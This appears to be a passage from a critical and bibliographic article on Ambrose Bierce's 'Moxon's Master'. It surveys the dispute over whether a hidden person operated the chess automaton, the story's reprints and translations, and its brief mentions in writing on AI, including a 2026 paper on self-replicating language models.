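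The point about the eyes is strong, though it depends on what the narrator saw in a flash and remembered for years. A critic who considers him unreliable about the machine could also doubt his account of the eyes. But Canty would then be accepting the narrator's account of the theatrical arm and the careless play while rejecting the one detail that counts against Canty's own reading.

The darkness is a weaker objection, because the narrator can still hear. He describes the victim's efforts to breathe as the most terrible part of the struggle, and two actors could have made those noises for him to hear. Canty thinks the candle falls too conveniently to be an accident. Putting it out might have been the plan, since darkness would let Haley get out of the costume. But it isn't clear that the players know anyone is there. The narrator knocked loudly and nobody answered, then he watched from the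 shadow beside the door. Moxon never looks at him.

Canty's ending has another difficulty, which Bleiler didn't raise. If the bolt kills Moxon, it strikes while Haley has him by the throat, yet Haley is then well enough to carry an unconscious man out of a burning house. If Moxon survives the bolt and dies in the fire, Haley has rescued the visitor and left Moxon, his employer and fellow performer, to burn. Either might happen, but Canty had promised an unambiguous explanation.

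Bleiler also accused Canty of misreporting the text, and the *Collected Works* version supports the charge. Canty gives the automaton a turban instead of a fez, but this doesn't hurt his argument, because a fez suggests a Turk just as well. His description of Haley as a blacksmith matters a little more. Bierce calls Haley "a skilled metal worker," which suggests someone who could build delicate machinery, and the narrator later calls the automaton a product of Haley's skill. Canty also says that the narrator leaves the house in a rage, though he leaves with a joke, and that Haley has a "haggard look" in the hospital, though he comes to the bedside smiling.

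### What Haley knows

Haley does not confirm that the automaton killed Moxon, though summaries of the story sometimes say he does. He only asks, "Do you know that?" The mistake is understandable, because the question's meaning depends on which word is stressed, and Bierce doesn't mark one. Haley is asking how sure the narrator is if the stress is on "know", but if it is on "you", he sounds surprised that the narrator has found out, which comes close to an admission.

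Rottensteiner bases his case against Haley on this conversation and on the rescue. He asks why Haley was out on such a night and how he reached the fire just in time. If Haley was the killer, he was already there. He would also have had a reason to visit the only witness and to suggest lightning before anyone suspected arson. Rottensteiner notes that Haley's remark to the narrator, "You may have to do a little explaining," applies equally well to Haley.

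Bleiler accepted the coincidence of Haley's arrival. He pointed out that Haley could have lived next door, and that fiction is full of coincidences like Hamlet turning up at Ophelia's funeral. Bleiler found it much harder to believe that a man who had just killed in a frenzy would save the one person who could accuse him, and then sit by his bed until he woke. He thought Haley was more likely shielding someone else.

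Rottensteiner had first suggested that Haley didn't want a second death on his conscience. In the November 1988 exchange, he offered a cleverer answer, that Haley needs the narrator alive because only a neutral witness could make anyone believe that a machine had killed Moxon. If both men had died and the police had suspected foul play, Haley would have been the obvious suspect.

But Haley doesn't behave like someone who wants the robot story told. He blames the fire on lightning and doesn't mention a machine until the narrator does. By then Moxon is buried, and Haley mentions nobody who suspects murder. An ordinary death in a fire would suit a murderer better than a strange story about clockwork, and he would have been safer still if the narrator had died too. Rottensteiner also dismisses the lightning too quickly. He says that the reader has only Haley's word for it, but the narrator himself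 describes the storm.

Rottensteiner reasonably asked Bleiler in return why, if the killer was Moxon's mistress, Haley would protect a woman who had murdered his employer and cost him his job. Bleiler had not said how Haley and the woman were connected. Canty later remarked that the logical step would have been to make her Haley's lover, but this adds another love affair that Bierce doesn't mention.

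Rottensteiner concluded that Haley must be either the murderer or an accessory who keeps silent about the murder. That follows only if there was a human killer and Haley knows it, and his silence has other possible explanations. On the literal reading, Haley helped build a machine that killed a man, and he might well look away for a long time out of fear before finding out how much the narrator saw. If he arrived after the killing, he might be wondering whether to believe the story at all.

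### The word "master"

Bleiler didn't think the "master" of the title could simply be the machine. In a passage that Rottensteiner quotes, he wrote that on the surface of the story Moxon masters the device twice, by subduing it in the workshop and by beating it at chess, and that the machine's killing him doesn't amount to mastery. He argued instead that "master" stands for "mistress", since a man who takes a mistress is taking a master. He proposed an entry for *The Devil's Dictionary*: "Mistress. A master." In 1988 Bleiler defended this as the kind of cynical wordplay that Bierce enjoyed.

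Rottensteiner took "master" to mean a master craftsman. The title would then refer openly to Haley while readers looked for someone with power over Moxon, much like Poe's purloined letter, which is hidden in plain sight. Bleiler called this unidiomatic and said that a purist like Bierce would never have written it. He was probably right, because although English has master builders and master mechanics, "Moxon's master" naturally means someone with authority over Moxon. In German, *Meister* is an everyday word for a qualified craftsman, so the idea may have come more easily to a critic from Vienna.

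Translators have mostly taken "Master" in the title to mean the stronger party, or have avoided the word. Author Wars lists the German *Moxons Herr und Meister* ("Moxon's Lord and Master", 1963) and *Stärker als Moxon* ("Stronger than Moxon", 1985), and the Italian *La creatura di Moxon* ("Moxon's Creature", 1964). These titles suit the plain meaning that Bleiler rejected, in which an invention ends up stronger than its inventor. Bleiler's objection is rather strict, because Moxon wins the game but doesn't survive it, an irony Bierce would have enjoyed as much as a pun on mistresses.

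None of these arguments can apply to the newspaper version, which had a different title. The later title may hint at a solution Bierce had in mind from the start, or it may just be a better title. Bleiler's observation that Bierce chose his titles carefully doesn't settle which.

### Knight's dentist

The science fiction writer and critic Damon Knight made fun of the whole dispute, in remarks that Library of America quotes. He praised Bierce's "ingenuity in creating puzzles for unborn scholars" and then offered a solution of his own, in which the culprit is Moxon's brother's dentist. Bierce never mentions a brother, which Knight found sinister in itself. The brother must have had a dentist, and Bierce doesn't mention him either. Dentists of the time used ether and chloroform, which Knight says are inflammable, and so the fire is explained. (Ether burns readily, but chloroform hardly burns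 at all.)

Knight is parodying readings that treat Bierce's omissions as evidence. The parody applies to the alcohol in Bleiler's reading and the love affair in Rottensteiner's, neither of which Bierce mentions. It applies less easily to Haley, because Bierce puts him in the workshop, at the fire and beside the hospital bed.

Library of America says that the hidden-person readings have "not gained much traction" since the 1990s. It allows at most that the closing conversation leaves Haley's part in the story, and especially in the fire, deliberately ambiguous. The critics themselves were less certain than Knight's parody makes them sound. Rottensteiner thought the fire had made it impossible to settle what happened. Bleiler admitted that he couldn't interpret every part of the story with confidence, and compared it to Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* (1898), whose readers still disagree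 about whether the governess sees ghosts or imagines them. By 1997 he was joking that someone should find Bierce, who had disappeared after leaving for Mexico in 1913, and ask him what he meant.

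## Reprints in robot anthologies and mentions in writing about AI

Damon Knight, who later made fun of the story's critics, reprinted "Moxon's Master" in *A Century of Science Fiction* in 1962, more than twenty years before Bleiler proposed that a woman was inside the machine. Author Wars lists more than thirty anthologies that contain the story, not counting collections of Bierce's own work. Some are about robots, and others are about monsters, murder or chess. Few of the people who bought them can have read the articles in *Science Fiction Studies*, so most readers probably got their first interpretation of the story from the anthology's title.

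### From psychic stories to thinking machines

These are the reprints that show most clearly how the story's company changed:

| Year | Anthology | Editor | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | *Famous Psychic Stories* | J. Walker McSpadden | Psychic and ghostly tales |
| 1928 | *Great Short Stories of Detection, Mystery and Horror* | Dorothy L. Sayers | Crime and the uncanny |
| 1943 | *The Pocket Book of Science-Fiction* | Donald A. Wollheim | Science fiction |
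| 1954 | *Science-Fiction Thinking Machines* | Groff Conklin | Robots, androids, computers |
| 1962 | *A Century of Science Fiction* | Damon Knight | Science fiction |
| 1972 | *Wondermakers* | Robert Hoskins | Science fiction |
| 1973 | *Androids, Time Machines and Blue Giraffes* | Roger Elwood and Vic Ghidalia | Science fiction |
| 1977 | *The Rivals of Frankenstein* | Michel Parry | Monsters |
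| 1977 | *Inside Information* | Abbe Mowshowitz | Computers in fiction |
| 1978 | *Robots Robots Robots* | Harry M. Geduld and Ronald Gottesman | Robots |
| 1982 | *Pawn to Infinity* | Fred and Joan Saberhagen | Chess |
| 1983 | *Machines That Think* | Isaac Asimov, Patricia S. Warrick and Martin H. Greenberg | Robots and computers |
| 2019 | *Menace of the Machine* | Mike Ashley | Dangerous AI |
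| 2020 | *We, Robots* | Simon Ings | AI |
| 2023 | *Robots Through the Ages* | Robert Silverberg and Bryan Thomas Schmidt | Robots |

McSpadden could hardly have called the story science fiction in 1920, because the term came into general use only at the end of that decade. Sayers, the detective novelist, had a choice of labels. Her publisher also sold her anthology in parts, and Author Wars lists the story in the part for mystery and horror. Bleiler and Rottensteiner later treated the story as a case for the reader to solve, but Sayers apparently didn't see it that way.

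Wollheim's 25-cent paperback presented the story as science fiction in 1943. In 1954 Conklin included it in an anthology with a narrower subject, which he called "thinking machines", and Bantam kept it in the 1964 paperback edition. Andrews (2021), in *Menace of the Machine*, a review of Ashley's anthology, calls Conklin's book the earliest anthology he knows of that covers artificial intelligence in general rather than only humanoid robots. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955, a year after Conklin's book.

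Reprinting the story in a book about robots gives away its first surprise, because readers of *Robots Robots Robots* know before the narrator does that Moxon's opponent is a machine. The narrator's later suspicion of a trick is also less convincing when the neighbouring stories are full of working robots.

Editors of crime and horror anthologies commit themselves less to one reading of the story. *Famous Psychic Stories* leads readers to expect a ghost and *Murder Most Foul* a murderer, but neither title rules out Haley as the killer. Editors of chess anthologies need only a story with a chess game in it. Some horror titles do promise an artificial creature, and *The Rivals of Frankenstein* does so about as plainly as Conklin's title. In 2015 the story also appeared in *Shadows of Carcosa: Tales of Cosmic Horror*, where readers may have expected something stranger than clockwork or a jealous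 workman.

### Asimov's nineteenth-century robot

*War with the Robots* is a reissue of *Machines That Think*, the 1983 anthology by Asimov, Warrick and Greenberg. Asimov Reviews' *Machines that Think* calls the new title a ludicrous case of a publisher repackaging a book against its editors' intentions, and describes a garish cover on which a machine soldier menaces the reader. The title suits "Moxon's Master" badly, since the story has one machine and one death. The jacket copy also dates the story to 1894, five years too early, and says it explores what happens when someone invents an intelligent machine.

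Inside the book, the editors were just as sure that the machine is real. Asimov Wiki's *Machines That Think* lists the story in a section of its own, "Before the Electronic Age: A Nineteenth-Century Robot". The section comes between Asimov's introduction, "Robots, Computers, and Fear", and "First Robot Stories", which opens with John Wyndham's "The Lost Machine" of 1932. The editors called Moxon's chess-player a robot but left it out of the first robot stories, perhaps because the word "robot" was newer than the story. Two years later, Bleiler published his argument that there was no robot.

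Library of America quotes the editors' main claim about Bierce, that his originality lay less in the chess-playing machine than in seeing the "radical philosophical implications of inventing a machine with intelligence." They are right about the chess, because the Turk had already made the idea familiar. Their claim about the philosophy is harder to accept, because Butler had already worked out more of the implications in *Erewhon*, in more detail and with better arguments.

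Moxon's panpsychism doesn't fit the claim very well either, since it implies that a chess-player differs from a fire-poker only in degree. The story's radical idea is about matter, and the invention is an example of it. The editors' remark is fairer if it means that Bierce put the philosophical argument and the working machine in the same story, which Butler had not done.

### Menace and creation

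Ashley also put the story first in *Menace of the Machine: The Rise of AI in Classic Science Fiction*. In a detailed review titled *Menace of the Machine*, Williams reports that Ashley's introduction begins with the present debate over AI, then goes back to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery early in the nineteenth century, and also covers Butler's novel and Hoffmann's automata. Ashley evidently thought that worry about intelligent machines predated Bierce.

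The second story in his book, Adeline Knapp's "The Discontented Machine" (1894), is older than the first. In it, a shoe company buys an expensive machine so that it can cut its strike-prone workforce, and the machine goes on strike. Knapp was satirising employers, and her machine, unlike Moxon's, is not dangerous. Still, it apparently acts on a grievance of its own, five years before Bierce's machine, which may have resented being checkmated. That is further evidence against calling "Moxon's Master" the first story of a machine that turns on its owner, although Knapp's machine only stops work.

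The publisher's description of *Menace of the Machine*, reproduced on LibraryThing, begins its list of dangers with a man "murdered by an automaton built for playing chess." The word "murdered" implies that the machine is real and that it meant to kill. Darlington (2021), in *Book Review*, goes further, saying that the machine can feel agitation and anger and is "a poor loser". He knows that the real chess machines were sideshow attractions for gullible customers, but he takes Bierce to be adding feelings to the idea and doesn't consider whether Moxon was also fooling someone. Williams is more careful, writing only that there is "someone, or something, else in the house."

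"Moxon's Master" appears in both Conklin's 1954 anthology and Ashley's, although Andrews says in his review that the two books have no stories in common.

Ashley introduces each story with a note on its author. Bookstooge, a reader on LibraryThing, complained that these notes kept him from judging the stories on their own merits. He objected more to the interruptions than to any particular interpretation, but an introduction probably harms "Moxon's Master" more than most stories, because the story depends on the reader not knowing what is in the next room.

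Ings gave the story a different emphasis a year later in *We, Robots*, an anthology of a hundred stories, by grouping it with others about making a creature. ECU Libraries' *We, robots* lists it third in the opening section, "It's alive!", which begins with a story about a golem, the clay man of Jewish legend, and also includes Melville's "The Bell-Tower". The heading is a famous line from the 1931 film of *Frankenstein*. It suits Moxon, because he argues that a machine in operation is alive before he has properly shown that it thinks. Risingshadow's *We, Robots* gives the publisher's plainer name for the section, "Making Robots". Ings put Butler's 1863 article in the last section, about machines replacing people.

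*Robots Through the Ages* (2023) seems to have used the newspaper title, since Author Wars lists that anthology under "A Night at Moxon's" and nearly all the others under "Moxon's Master". If so, its readers didn't see "master", the word in the title that puzzled Bleiler and Rottensteiner.

### Translations

The story has also appeared in at least seven languages besides English. Author Wars lists translated titles from 1963 to 2005, and some of them change what a reader expects. The Spanish *Una partida de ajedrez* ("A Game of Chess", 1966) mentions neither a master nor a machine. The Portuguese *O feitiço e o feiticeiro* ("The Spell and the Sorcerer", 1985) recalls a proverb about a spell that turns against its caster, so it nearly gives away the ending. The Dutch *Moxons leermeester* (1967) translates "master" as "teacher", which is odd because Moxon does nearly all the teaching.

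BookBrainz, an open database of books, lists three German translators of the story. Haefs titled it *Moxons Herr*, which means Moxon's lord or master and excludes Rottensteiner's reading of "master" as a master craftsman. Schmitz's title, *Moxons Meister*, allows that reading.

### Peck and the sinister chess machine

Writers on AI seldom cite the story. Those who do mostly write for general readers, and they use it as an early warning about machines. The novelist Michael Peck gives the fullest treatment in *On the Literature of Cyborgs, Robots, and Other Automata* (2016), where he argues that automata anticipated both artificial intelligence and the public's fear of it. He traces the literature from Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, to Bierce. In his account, the Turk linked chess with logic and eventually with software, which made it easy to imagine the same logic turned sinister.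 He says Bierce was one of the first to make this scepticism explicit.

Peck gets several details wrong. He dates the story to 1909, as Rottensteiner and Canty did, so it comes last in his survey, after Baum's Tiktok of 1907, when it should come before Tiktok. He places Moxon's remark about consciousness and rhythm "at the outset", but Moxon makes it near the end of the conversation, after returning with scratches on his face. Peck also has the narrator leave in frustration and return to find the machine strangling Moxon. In Bierce's story the narrator leaves with a joke, returns in a state of exaltation and watches the game from the shadows before the machine attacks Moxon.

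This last mistake matters most, because it removes the scene in which the narrator suspects a trick. Peck explains well how the Turk deceived people and calls it a false automaton. He then describes "Moxon's Master" as a fantastical version of the Turk without asking whether Moxon's machine might be false as well.

Peck's summary of Moxon's philosophy is half right. He connects it with Julien Offray de La Mettrie, the French physician who argued in 1747 that man is a machine, and adds that such a mechanism only "thinks it thinks." This adapts a line near the start of the story, where Moxon asks whether a man isn't a machine and says that a man thinks, "or thinks he thinks." Peck leaves out the statement that a man thinks and adds "only", which turns a passing quip into the conclusion that people don't really think. Moxon's argument requires that people do think, because they are his first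 example of thinking machines.

It also isn't clear that logic turns sinister in the story. Anger or a mechanical fault would explain Moxon's death at least as well as calculation, and the machine's logic isn't good enough to win the game.

Peck ends with Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service launched in 2005 that pays people to do small tasks computers can't. He takes it as a sign that man has become subservient to one of his machines, and presents it as fitting the uneasy relationship Bierce showed "between man and computer", though the story has no computer in it. Amazon named the service after a machine with a person inside, so if the comparison supports any reading of Bierce, it supports the reading that a person is hidden in Moxon's machine, which Peck doesn't mention.

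### HAL, a comic strip and a decaying copy

Library of America quoted Peck's sentence about scepticism in its 2018 headnote to the story. A companion page introduced the story through HAL 9000, the computer that turns against a spacecraft's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The page credits Joshi "along with many other scholars" with the claim that Bierce's story "started it all", but it also quotes Joshi's own judgement, which is more cautious. The headnote mentions that some critics deny there was a robot, but the companion page does not.

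A reader made a similar connection on the website of Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist who writes about the risks of AI. Omohundro (2015), in *Taylor & Francis comic strip*, posted a comic about the possible dangers of a sophisticated chess robot. His publisher had made it to go with the film *Terminator Genisys*. The reader replied that Bierce had written "an AI classic" over a century earlier, about an engineer whose chess robot "terminates" him during a game. This summary is roughly accurate, though the robot attacks just after the checkmate.

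Omohundro thanked the reader and said he hadn't seen the story. He apparently chose a chess robot as his example in writing about AI risk without having come across Bierce's, so the example is not evidence that the story influenced him. The reader seems to have known the story from his teens in the 1960s. Author Wars shows that Dell, Bantam and Pan published paperback anthologies containing it in that decade.

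In November 2026, "Moxon's Master" appeared as filler in a research paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026). Hintze asked whether a language model, a program that learns to predict text, could reproduce and evolve. Hintze gave small models a "genome", a string of text that a computer runs as a program to train a new model. The new model learns to write the same string. Any copying mistakes pass to the next generation if the program still works.

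In one line of descent, the genome also carried an abridged "Moxon's Master" of 2,141 bytes (roughly one per character). Hintze stored it as comments, which a computer skips when running a program. Selection favoured models that produced working offspring with fewer resources, and damage to the story did not harm them. Over 300 steps, the text lost its title, "answer" became "answe", and two deletions cut it to 1,282 bytes, so every later copy took fewer resources. Its meaning also moved steadily away from the original's, by a standard measure of text similarity.

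Hintze uses the decay to show that whatever isn't under selection will drift, and another text of the same length would presumably have worked as well. The paper's larger question is whether language models can count as alive, which may be why Hintze picked this story, but Hintze doesn't explain the choice. Hintze offers no view of Moxon or his machine, and describes the story only as text that is "copied but never read."
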